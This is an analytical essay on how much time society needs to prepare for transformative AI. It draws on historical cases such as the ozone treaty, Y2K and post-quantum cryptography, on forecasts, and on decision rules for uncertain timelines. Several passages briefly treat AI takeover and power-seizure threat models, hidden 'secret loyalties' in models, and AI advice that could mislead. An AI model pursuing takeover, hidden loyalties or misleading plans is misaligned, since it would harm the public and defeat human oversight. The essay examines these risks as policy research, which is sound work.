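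The ozone treaty is the most successful of the five cases, but it still came 13 years after the warning and two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. It worked because the damage was gradual and reversible. People could watch ozone levels fall and then rise again, so countries could strengthen a treaty that started out too weak. A similar delay would be disastrous with a technology that allowed only one serious failure.

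Luck also helped the phase-out of CFCs, because a few large companies made most of the world's supply and could sell the replacements. AI is also concentrated in a few companies, but a safer substitute for a highly capable AI system might be worth much less to them than the original.

### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. On 1 January 2000, many of their programs would read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate ages, debts or delivery dates. Robert Bemer, an American computer scientist, warned of this in print in 1971. Few managers took notice, because they expected to replace their software long before 2000 and would have had to pay from their own budgets for a fix that benefited their successors.

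The US Social Security Administration began repairing its software in 1989, after a program failed to handle payments due beyond 1999. It needed about nine years to check and correct more than 30 million lines of code. Most organisations started much later. The magazine *Computerworld* published a widely read warning by the engineer Peter de Jager in 1993, but President Clinton did not set up a council to coordinate US preparations until February 1998, less than two years before 2000.

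Governments and companies started late on the Year 2000 computer bug but spent an estimated $300 billion worldwide on it, and the date passed with few serious failures. In Britain, a faulty program gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a Down's syndrome test. A system that processed American spy satellite data broke down and took days to recover fully.

Some critics think much of the money was wasted, because countries such as Italy and South Korea did less and had few problems. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because those countries depended less on old programs and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. Still, their experience means that nobody can say how much of the disaster the repairs prevented.

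The Y2K repairs were unusually well suited to a late start. Organisations could check their programs at the same time, so spending more money made the work finish sooner. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward to see what broke. They also knew exactly when the deadline was, so no manager could argue that it might come years later. Some preparation for AI is similar, such as replacing vulnerable hospital software, but the parts of alignment research that must be done in sequence are not.

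### Codes that a quantum computer could break

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly find the factors of very large numbers. The most widely used codes are secure because ordinary computers cannot do this in any practical amount of time. A large quantum computer would therefore make them vulnerable, but nobody knew when, or whether, engineers could build one, and for more than 20 years most organisations did nothing to prepare.

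The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose new codes in 2016 and received 82 proposals. Experts around the world then spent years trying to break them, which was slow but necessary. In 2022, after two rounds of review, one researcher broke a leading candidate for digital signatures in a weekend on a laptop. A few months later, two other researchers broke another candidate in about an hour. NIST published its first three final standards in August 2024.

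Replacing the old codes is taking longer still. NIST advises organisations to find every place where they use a vulnerable code and plan how to replace it, because the codes are buried in products and services throughout their systems. The US previously aimed to finish by 2035. In June 2026 President Trump brought the date forward for the most sensitive federal systems, by four to five years according to The Hacker News (2026). The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) requires agencies to change how those systems agree on secret keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign messages and software by the end of 2031. Other federal systems still have until 2035 (*NIST IR 8547*, 2024). National security agencies follow separate rules and must buy products with quantum-safe codes from 2027 (The Quantum Insider, *Quantum Security Deadlines are Here*).

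Even if everyone meets these dates, the most sensitive systems will not be safe until 15 years after the standards effort began, and the rest until 19 years after. The effort has had broad agreement among experts, a clear technical goal and no powerful industry trying to stop it. In 2026, ten years in, the standards are finished but agencies are still deciding what to replace first. Coker (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* that NIST issued advice on this only in October.

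The danger has meanwhile come closer. In 2019 Google researchers estimated that breaking one common code would take a quantum computer with 20 million qubits, its basic units of information. In 2025 they reduced the estimate to under a million. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* sets the company's own deadline at 2029, partly because of such progress. In *Yikes, Encryption’s Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, compares the task to the year 2000 computer repairs, though it calls the analogy imperfect. One important difference is that the year 2000 repairs had a fixed deadline, which could not move closer as this one has.

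Spies can copy encrypted data today and read it once they have a quantum computer, so a file that must stay secret for 20 years needs quantum-resistant encryption long before that computer exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this as a simple inequality. For some secrets, the deadline for switching has already passed. Preparation for AI can have a similarly early deadline, because a government that steals a model's weights in 2028 will still have them in 2036.

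Near the end of 2026, leading AI companies unexpectedly added to the pressure to move faster. *What's With The Sudden Sense Of Urgency About 'Q-Day'?* (Lynn, 2026) reports that they had told the US government about new findings on the codes now in use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft then backed the National Security Agency's call for a faster switch to new codes, according to TechRadar's *'We're not doomed': why you shouldn't panic about the AI cryptography threat*. Cryptographers designed the new codes to resist ordinary computers as well as quantum ones, so their work may also help against AI, a threat few of them had in mind in 2016.

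### How much of the warning people used

In the table, "serious action" begins when people with power over the outcome commit large resources or accept real limits. Dating this is partly a matter of judgement, so two cases have more than one figure.

| Case | Years of warning | Years before serious action | Was the date known? | Could people check results on the way? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
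| Atomic bomb | 11 (1934–45) | 5 to the secrecy campaign, 8 to the full US programme | No | Hardly | Germany built no bomb, but an arms race followed |
| Recombinant DNA | Almost none | 2 (1972–74) | The risk was immediate | Only partly | Scientists kept the rules, and the danger proved slight |
| Ozone layer | 11 (1974–85) | 4 to the US spray-can ban, 13 to the Montreal Protocol | No | Yes | Serious damage, now healing |
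| Year 2000 problem | 29 (1971–2000) | About 25 | Yes, exactly | Yes | Few serious failures |
| Quantum-safe codes | 32 so far | 22 (1994–2016) | No | Partly | Not yet known |

About 73% of the time available after Szilárd's warning had passed when the United States committed itself fully. For the year 2000 warning, the figure was about 86%. If quantum computers can break today's codes in 2031, the figure for that warning will be about 59%. The same proportional delays would leave between one and a half and four years of serious work in a ten-year horizon. That might be enough to install better security in many organisations, but not to write standards like NIST's, which took eight years.

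This comparison may be too gloomy, because warnings about AI began long before 2026. The mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and MIRI has worked on alignment since the early 2000s. Companies and governments already spend far more on AI safety than anyone spent on Szilárd's idea in 1936. The next ten years could therefore come late in a long period of warning, when people have usually started to act. But they have usually acted after an event that was hard to dispute, such as the discovery of fission or the ozone hole, and there may be no such event for AI that leaves ten years to respond.

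### Six features that make early action hard

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for past efforts that resembled work on AI risk. Its *Examples of early action on risks* lists six features that might make such efforts unlikely to succeed. Katja Grace drew up the list after talking to Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell about why AI safety work seemed unpromising to him.

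The danger is unlike earlier problems, and highly credentialed scientists aren't very worried about it. The prediction is more complicated than the basic physics of climate change. The solution is useful only against that danger, unlike basic research, which would be worth doing anyway. People get one attempt and little feedback about whether their efforts are working. They begin to act at least 15 years before they expect the danger to arrive.

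The scores below for the bomb and recombinant DNA mostly follow AI Impacts and Grace. The other scores are rougher judgements. The bomb column covers Szilárd's patent, and the AI column assumes transformative AI is ten years away.

| Feature | Bomb | DNA | Ozone | Year 2000 | Quantum | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Doubting scientists | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
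| Complex prediction | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Narrow solution | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Little feedback | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Disputed |
| Fifteen years' notice | Probably | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Szilárd's patent achieved almost nothing despite having all or nearly all of the six features, while the year 2000 repairs succeeded on a problem that had hardly any of them. AI Impacts considers the patent a reasonably good match for AI safety work, though it is unsure how soon Szilárd expected nuclear weapons. When Grace made her comparison in 2015, the situation with AI looked much like Szilárd's. Few leading AI researchers were working on the risks, and most of those few expected the danger to be more than 15 years away.

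AI looks less unusual now than it did in 2015. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, have warned that it could lead to human extinction, although others of similar standing disagree. A ten-year horizon also falls short of 15 years. If each "yes" counts as one point and each "partly" or "disputed" as half a point, AI scores three and a half, the same as ozone. It would have scored about five in 2015.

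The improvement is partly misleading, since AI loses one of those points only because the danger is closer. A distant danger is hard to prepare for because people feel little urgency and the details are unclear, but a near one leaves less time for slow work, so a shorter warning is not a good reason to feel safer about AI.

Weighting the cases equally also obscures how much feedback seems to matter. Ozone and the year 2000 problem are the clearest successes and the only cases where people could easily tell whether their efforts were working. MIRI disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether this will be possible with AI. If MIRI is right that it won't be, ozone is a poor guide to preparing for AI.

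### Why five cases can show so little

These cases became well known because people acted on them. Grace notes that the main actions around Asilomar mostly achieved their immediate goals, but that this is perhaps unsurprising, since people later picked them out for being important. AI Impacts asks a related question: if there are few successful efforts with all six features, is that because such efforts usually fail or because hardly anyone makes them? The shortage would be a good reason for pessimism only if such efforts usually fail.

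Other warnings seem to have achieved much less. In 1925 American public health experts warned that leaded petrol would slowly poison people, and the last country to sell it for ordinary cars stopped in 2021. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria, and antibiotic resistance now kills more than a million people a year. A table with these two cases in place of Asilomar and the year 2000 problem would suggest that early warnings rarely achieve much. A list of warnings about dangers that never appeared would suggest that most warnings were a waste of effort, but few people remember warnings of that kind.

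Even without this bias, there are too few cases to settle the matter. Only the bomb, ozone depletion and the year 2000 problem were clearly real dangers with known outcomes. On a generous count, two of the three went well. If the cases had been picked at random, that result would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99% (95% confidence interval).

How long these efforts took is more reliable evidence than whether they succeeded, because people did not choose these cases for their speed. The move to quantum-safe cryptography is taking 15 years, so it would be surprising if thousands of organisations adopted a new AI safety standard in two. But the time needed also depends on the kind of task, as the four-year rush to fix the Y2K bug shows.

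Chance can also change how much warning people get. In 1934, the year Szilárd applied for his patent, Fermi's team in Rome split uranium atoms without realising it, and thought they had made new, heavier elements. Physicists and chemists missed the correct explanation for another four years. If Fermi's team had found it at once, governments could have started work on the bomb well before the war, and Szilárd might have had only a few years of warning instead of 11.

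## What can be left to later AI and what must be done first

By the mid-2030s, AI may be able to do in days some of the preparation that would take people years today. This is the case for deferral, or leaving a problem until more capable AI can help solve it. If such AI arrives gradually, it could do much of the work in the last few years before society needs the results. But if most of the change comes in the final year or two, people will have little time to use its help, and may already have wasted much of the decade waiting.

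William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse conclude in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) that some problems can be left to later AI but many can't. They expect change to be very fast once AI can do research.

### How AI could fit a century of progress into a decade

Their argument starts with the growth of research effort, which is about 4% a year for humans. In early 2025, AI's research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to match it, was growing at least 25-fold a year. It was growing this fast because the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power companies had to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. This growth hardly affects total research while AI's share is small. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, the total will grow at close to AI's rate.

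Twice as many researchers don't make twice as much progress, because they duplicate each other's work and because new ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with a standard model from the economics of growth:

*g* = *α* × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4

Here *g* is the yearly growth of technology, *S* is research effort, *A* is the current level of technology and *α* is a constant. With research effort growing at 4% a year, technology improves by about 1.25% a year. A century of progress in a decade requires ten times that rate. Research effort would have to jump 21.5-fold at the start (because 21.5^0.75 is about 10) and then grow by 40% a year to make up for ideas getting harder to find, a total increase of roughly 600-fold over ten years. In the paper's conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches humanity's. Over ten years, that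 is a ten-million-fold increase, enough for about 300 years of progress.

The obvious weakness is that much research has to wait for experiments, such as drug trials. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields like mathematics and computer science could provide most of the progress, and that AI could plan each physical experiment far more carefully than people can. To be cautious, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which is still a thousandth of what their conservative scenario provides.

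A footnote in the paper, based on a point from Phil Trammell, gives a less favourable model in which extra researchers soon run out of useful work to do in parallel, so progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. The ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, and only by the end of the decade. If research effort grows steadily, average growth over the ten years is about seven times today's, which would fit about 70 years of progress into ten. The figure would be lower if the model also assumed that ideas get harder to find. The authors concede that on this model their case "no longer seems clear". But governments would also struggle with 70 years of change in a decade, so the argument for preparing doesn't depend on a full century of progress.

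The fast decade begins when AI matches human researchers. If that takes ten years, most of the new technology will arrive after 2036, but AI itself could start improving much faster before then. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a 60% chance that an intelligence explosion driven by better software would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Ege Erdil raises the serious objection that a shortage of chips would slow this down, but Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that the shortage may well not matter until late in the process.

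Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that the most extreme kind of growth is harder to reach than recent models imply, because each generation of AI needs time to build the next. If building a generation always takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 generations a year, however capable each one is. At that rate, a legislature would still have very little time to respond to any of them.

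### The last century in ten years

To show what such a pace would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis is over in 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

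If people also thought and negotiated ten times faster, history would turn out the same. The danger comes from speeding up technology alone. In a second version of the thought experiment, technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. US regulators met to consider the first Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law required them to give 15 days' notice. At ten times the normal pace, more than 50 years' worth of new technology would have arrived between the EU proposing its AI Act and first gaining the power to fine developers of advanced models.

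### What the early years are good for

If AI's research effort grows fivefold a year, 80% of the research AI does in a decade takes place in the last year and 96% in the last two. At 25-fold a year, the last year alone accounts for 96%. An early start therefore adds almost nothing to work that AI will later do well and in bulk. For example, if AI will soon be far better than people at finding new drugs, the candidates people find by hand today will mainly help patients who need treatment before then.

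The first eight years still contain 80% of the decade's working days and most of its elections and treaty meetings. A treaty that needs three years of talks has to be under discussion by the end of the seventh year, no matter how much AI is available in the tenth. The early years of a compressed decade add little to research that AI can do in parallel, but they may be the only period long enough for negotiating, hiring and building.

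Leaving problems to later AI is safer if AI arrives gradually. Negotiators who had excellent AI advisers from 2031 could use them for five years and find out how reliable they were before depending on them. In the compressed case, they might have a few months. Even in the gradual case, though, AI can't help with problems that people have already settled badly.

### When a problem cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe four situations in which the argument for focusing only on alignment now does not hold. A sceptic might argue that if superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and nothing else will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve everything else.

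A problem may arise before the AI that could solve it. AI that can flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods might appear before AI that can help govern its use. Governments can sometimes avoid this by delaying the problem, for example by agreeing not to use a technology until better advice is available.

The chance to act may also end early. AI researchers could agree not to work for any company that crosses certain lines, but they will lose most of their leverage once AI can do their jobs. AI already carries out a growing share of Anthropic's research, so that chance may be gone well before 2036.

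Some solutions take a long time to put in place, and AI can't speed them up much. Politicians and chief executives usually serve for years, so most of the people in charge when superintelligence arrives will have taken office before anyone knew it was close. They will also need enough background knowledge to judge what AI tells them, which takes more than a week to acquire.

Finally, a fair agreement may be possible only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each have 10 units of resources and an even chance of winning a decisive advantage. The winner will end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. Each country values every tenfold increase equally, whether from 10 units to 100 or from 100 to 1,000, so the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units.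 An even split would give each of them 5,000, so both should strongly prefer to share.

The bargain gets harder to reach as one side pulls ahead. The United States would accept an even split only while its chance of winning was below about 92%. At 95%, it would value the gamble at about 6,300 units, so it would demand at least that much. After winning, it would have no selfish reason to share anything.

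Making the winner keep its promise is harder, because sanctions and a bad reputation mean little to a country that can take everything. The essay suggests that the two countries could grow in step, so that neither could ever win by cheating once, or could build AI systems to enforce the terms. Nobody has tested enforcement of that kind. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, the author's summary of the essay, also warns that people could commit themselves to hugely consequential terms before they are wise enough, and calls for serious guardrails. An expiry date would be a sensible guardrail, because it would let people correct a bad deal later with better advice.

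### Weapons

New weapons could arrive before the AI that would help defend against them. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, a drone the size of a large beetle could carry poison or explosives, and one for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. A swarm currently costs much less to build than to stop. Biological weapons could be worse, because a single release of an engineered disease might kill most people unless governments had prepared extensively.

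The defences are mostly physical, such as stockpiles of protective suits, systems that detect new diseases, and lamps that disinfect indoor air with a form of ultraviolet light. AI might design a better suit in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make millions of them. Work on norms for autonomous weapons should also start now. Governments were still forming these norms when the paper appeared in 2025, and the norms could affect how many drones countries build later.

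Defences against nanotechnology (machines that assemble materials atom by atom) can mostly wait, because the authors expect nanotechnology to arrive after AI has become much more helpful. They would still like a few people to become experts in it now, because it could affect other problems.

### Concentration of power

Very little of the work to stop a small group from seizing power with AI can wait. A dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order or change sides, but an automated army might do neither. A group could seize power this way before AI was able to take over by itself, because helping people who already have power is a much easier task for AI. Afterwards, nobody else could ask a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, since the group would control it.

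Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* suggests that developers audit their models for secret loyalties and give several parties access to the most capable ones, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Companies also need to decide in advance what a model should do if, for example, a US president gives it an order that may be unconstitutional. Almost every American today would probably agree that no small group should be able to seize the government, but rules to prevent this will be harder to pass once it is clear which group they would restrain.

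Decisions that voters can revise are less urgent. For example, deciding how to tax an economy several times richer than today's could wait for better advice, provided that people can still vote when that advice is available.

### Digital minds

Some future AI systems might be conscious, or might matter morally for other reasons, and experts don't agree on how to tell. This looks like an ideal problem to leave to a superintelligence. Acting too early could also be dangerous. If every copy of an AI had a vote, for instance, most political power would go to whichever system copied itself fastest, so voting rights should wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some rights would make an AI takeover easier, but that others, such as the right to own property, might make one less likely by giving AI a peaceful way to pursue its goals.

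Modest protections for AI systems are more urgent, because companies may soon own vast numbers of them and could profit from training them to deny having feelings, whether or not they do. The paper compares this to factory farming, where breeders have selected chickens to grow as fast as possible. It recommends starting research now on which rights would make sense, and suggests basic design rules, such as requiring that any conscious AI be able to express its interests accurately and refuse a task for good reasons.

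In a November 2026 essay for Forethought, *How long is the long reflection?*, Stefan Torges argues that AI can quickly improve people's knowledge but not their values, which change only through experience and practice. If Torges is right, people who received a correct theory of AI consciousness in 2036 might still need decades to care about its implications.

### Space

Rules for space seem the least urgent of the four problems, but first claims there could last a very long time. Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the sun's output, so industry in space could eventually be far larger than all industry on Earth. A country with a brief technological lead could use it to claim space resources first and become permanently dominant without attacking anyone.

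The period in which nobody knows who will win may already be ending. A November 2026 Forethought podcast discusses how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. Expecting such a lead would give the United States less reason to share.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements on space by about 2027 and thought these could set lasting precedents, since the last significant one had hardly changed in nearly 60 years. But a treaty can last after it stops working well, and the astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* that the Cold War-era institutions that govern space no longer serve their purpose effectively.

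Governments could start by regulating asteroid mining and temporarily banning missions beyond the solar system unless most countries consent. These rules could take effect only once the space economy reached, say, 1% of the size of Earth's. Deciding how to divide the stars can wait, because the ban would give people time to consult a superintelligence before anyone claimed another star.

The table sorts the work on all four problems into what can be left to later AI and what must be done first. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves say that nanotechnology can wait, and the other entries in that column come from applying their conditions.

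| Problem | Start now | Can wait | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted weapons | Stockpiles, disease detection, norms on autonomous weapons | Most defences against nanotechnology | Factories and treaties take years, while nanotechnology will probably come late |
| Concentration of power | Audits for secret loyalties, several suppliers, rules on which orders AI will refuse | Tax policy for a much richer economy | Whoever seizes power early will control later AI |
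| Digital minds | Research on rights, basic design rules | Voting rights | Owners will resist protections more as their profits grow, but votes would be hard to take back |
| Space | Rules on mining, a temporary limit on leaving the solar system | Dividing up other stars | First claims may be permanent, and a ban can postpone the largest ones |

### Whether the help can be trusted, and who gets it first

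Leaving preparation to later AI works only if that AI honestly helps people who want to prepare. Its plans might look good and still be wrong, which is also a risk in automated alignment research. Help may also reach the people who need it too late, because AI companies can use their own models before a ministry or hospital has bought them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that self-improving AI would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them.

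MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that people can influence all of this now. In 2025, American and British officials in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best public models. Governments could change their purchasing and confidentiality rules before AI advice becomes vital, and getting access even a few months sooner could matter a great deal in a fast transition. Developers could give many people access to superintelligent advice while withholding dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a biological weapon. They could also train models to challenge a politician's opinions and to refuse to help anyone seize power. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes an independent organisation that would test models for such traits and hold developers to their own published standards.

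This is a good answer to slow adoption but a weaker one to racing. Even if a ministry got a new model on the same day as its developer, the ministry would have to consult other departments before acting on the model's advice, while the developer could start an experiment that afternoon. Plan A would give slower institutions time to catch up by halting AI at the level of top experts. The plan to shape AI's character also assumes that developers can make a model behave as they specify, and the authors accept that this depends on solving alignment.

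MacAskill and Moorhouse also list ways to slow the explosion, including compulsory tests before release and an earlier start. If researchers found better algorithms now, fewer would be left to discover in a rush later, and the fastest period would be less extreme. By their own conditions, an earlier start has a serious drawback. Starting in 2033 instead of 2036 would remove three of the years in which governments could negotiate treaties and build up stockpiles, and nobody can be sure that the rise would be gentler.

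## Judging whether ten years is enough when the date is uncertain

If the median forecast for transformative AI is ten years away, preparation that takes ten years has a 50% chance of being late. People who want better odds have to finish earlier. How much earlier depends on the chance of arrival in each of the first few years, which can differ a great deal between forecasts with the same median.

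### The chance of finishing in time

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord reports a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The median was 2030, but Kokotajlo gave about a 10% chance that it would arrive within a year and about a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord divides the forecast by US presidential terms: a 28% chance of arrival by January 2029, 35% in the next four years, 13% in the four years after that, and 24% later still.

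Suppose a government begins preparing at the start of 2027. If the work takes two years, the government has a 72% chance of finishing in time, because the chance that AI arrives by January 2029 is 28%. If the work takes six years, AI must also not arrive during the next presidential term, and the chance of finishing in time falls to 37%. For ten years of work, it is 24%. These figures are slightly too low because the 28% includes some chance that AI arrives during 2026, before the work begins. Even if that chance were the whole 10% that Kokotajlo gave to the first year, ruling it out would raise the figures only to 80%, 41% and 27%.

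Ord's own forecast is later and more spread out. Counting from early 2026, he gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, about 20% within five, 50% by 2038 and 90% within a century. He gives only these probabilities, so the six- and ten-year figures in his column are estimates between them.

| Length of a preparation begun in January 2027 | Chance of finishing in time, on Kokotajlo's forecast | The same, on Ord's forecast |
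|---|---|---|
| Two years | 72% | About 90% |
| Six years | 37% | About 70% |
| Ten years | 24% | About 55% |

Kokotajlo has since shortened his forecast. In its November update, the AI Futures Project put the chance of a very similar milestone before 2028 at 35–65%. On those figures, even a one-year project that starts in January 2027 has a 35–65% chance of finishing before the milestone.

In Ord's forecast, the date by which transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving is only about a quarter of the way to the median date. If a forecast had the same proportions and a median of ten years, only work that takes two and a half years or less would have at least a 90% chance of being finished before transformative AI arrives. There would also be about a 10% chance that people had more than 80 years to prepare.

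On Ord's forecast, AI has roughly a 4% chance of arriving in any one year between 2029 and 2038, so each year that a government delays a six-year project lowers the chance of finishing it before AI arrives by about four percentage points. On Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, delaying a two-year project by a year lowers that chance by nearly nine points.

### Why planners can't wait for a better forecast

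Planning would be easier if forecasters agreed on a narrower range of dates, but there is little sign that they will. In a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can check a forecaster's record on an event that has not happened. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI, which found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in a single year. Rewording the question can move the answer by ten to 15 years. Both changes are at least as long as the decade that governments are being asked to plan for.

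Ord warns officials not to pick whichever credible date is most convenient. An official who does this, he says, is like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, because the experts also think it may not erupt. He also warns officials not to wait until the experts agree. They will probably agree only when very capable AI is about to arrive, and by then only the crudest measures will be possible.

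### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have had to plan for an unknown date since the 1990s, and they have a simple rule for it. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, wrote for organisations whose codes a quantum computer could break. They should worry if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is the number of years their data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years they need to switch to safer codes, and *z* is the number of years until the quantum computer exists. The rule adds *x* to the ordinary comparison between lead time and horizon, because a spy can copy data now and decode it later.

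Some preparation for AI has the same structure. Suppose an AI company needs four years to secure its research, and anything a spy steals stays useful for eight years, for a total of 12. If transformative AI is ten years away, the company should have started two years ago. If it starts now, anything stolen in the third and fourth years will still be useful when transformative AI arrives.

Mosca's rule treats *z* as a known number. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, replaces it with a probability that the organisation keeps revising. The organisation should switch once the probability crosses a threshold, which depends on the cost of switching and on how long its secrets must last. If the date is certain, this reduces to Mosca's inequality. Because the date is uncertain, anyone who publishes a deadline accepts some chance of being late, whether or not they state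 it. An official who set a target of January 2037 for AI preparation would accept about a 45% chance of being late on Ord's forecast and 76% on Kokotajlo's earlier one.

*GAUGE* shows that the 2035 US target for replacing vulnerable encryption is defensible for data that soon loses its value, but too late for data that must stay secret for decades. This is another reason to give each preparation for AI its own date.

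Even in cryptography, where the threat is much better defined, planners who use different models reach different conclusions. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of model that traced their differing conclusions to three choices: how to represent the arrival date, how heavily to discount the future, and whether to count a data theft as harmful when it happens or only when the thief can read the data. Planners for AI face the same three choices and don't agree on any of them.

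### Planning for the 10% date

A more cautious rule is to be ready by the date when there is a 10% chance that transformative AI has arrived. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts which questions AI forecasters should work on. One suggestion was to identify a "minimum viable timeline" for decision-makers, for example the date by which strong AI is 10% likely. The experts gave it 3 out of 5 for importance, against an average of 3.8 for all the questions, and 2.5 for feasibility, though only eight of them scored it and they disagreed widely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noted that it raised a problem of decision-making under deep uncertainty but didn't explore it further.

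The idea deserved more attention, because the median is a poor guide when being late is much worse than being early. But there is nothing special about 10%. In the simplest case, a preparation costs *C*, and lacking it when AI arrives would cost *L*. It is then worth having if the chance *p* that AI arrives before people would otherwise be ready satisfies

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

A 10% threshold is right if the loss would be ten times the cost of preparing. A cheap emergency plan that might prevent an enormous loss is worth having even if the chance is 1% or less, while an expensive retraining programme might not be worth starting until the chance reaches 25%.

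The 10% rule also doesn't help with slow work. On Ord's forecast, the rule's date falls in early 2029, which is too soon to complete a new arms treaty or build a new scientific field. If governments dropped everything they couldn't finish by then, they would give up ten-year projects that still had a better than even chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives.

### Hedging and long projects

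Ord recommends planning for several possible dates at once. He would hedge by giving early arrival more weight than its probability alone would give it, because people would be least prepared then. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. People who already work on AI risk may hedge too much, to the point of betting on an early date.

Ord thinks they undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. Ten years ago, he didn't know what the researcher Allan Dafoe meant when he described a new field called AI governance. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete to consult them. Ord long believed there was no time to write another book about the largest risks. He now thinks he was wrong, because a one-in-five chance that the book comes too late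 reduces its expected value by only a fifth.

The table of probabilities shows how much better a slow project has to be than a fast one to be worth choosing. On Ord's forecast, a six-year project is the better choice if its benefits, once complete, are at least 1.3 times those of a two-year project (90% divided by 70%). On Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, they would have to be about twice as large. For a ten-year project, the figures are 1.6 and 3. Ord says that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so some ten-year projects would be worth choosing even on Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, though very few would be on the November update.

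This comparison leaves out another advantage of quick work. Fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so an extra person makes more difference today. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Allowing for both, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

Long projects also have to work in a world that has changed. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, there will have been two more presidential elections, the leading companies may have changed, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord therefore advises people with long plans to rely less on the politicians and companies that are powerful today. They should also be careful about what they predict in public. Many people understood *AI 2027* to be a firm prediction, and he expects some of them to dismiss the whole subject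 if 2027 passes without major change.

### Measures that are useful whatever the date

Sarma and colleagues look for measures that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, or comes from methods quite unlike today's. Their examples for governments are technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. They separate these from measures that make sense only under a particular forecast, such as strict near-term safety requirements if AI is expected soon, or a wait-and-see policy on jobs if it isn't.

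Measures that depend on the date should respond to different kinds of evidence. Security rules should respond to what AI has been shown to do, even before it is sold, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for workers can respond to actual job losses, provided that governments have already built the systems to deliver it, which takes years of legislation and administration. Support for research should continue regardless of this evidence.

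This rule is the easiest to follow, because people don't have to agree on dates first. It is also the least demanding. Everyone can agree on hiring more experts, but the measures on which the three main views disagree, such as an agreement to slow AI development, are valuable only if dangerous AI is fairly near. A government that took only measures suited to every forecast would never choose any of these disputed measures. Sarma and colleagues also concede that many of their measures would not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right.

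Triggers may still not lead officials to act in time. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown tests that researchers designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise against making responses automatic. But if officials can reinterpret each trigger once it is met, they can also keep finding reasons to wait.

### Early work and late work

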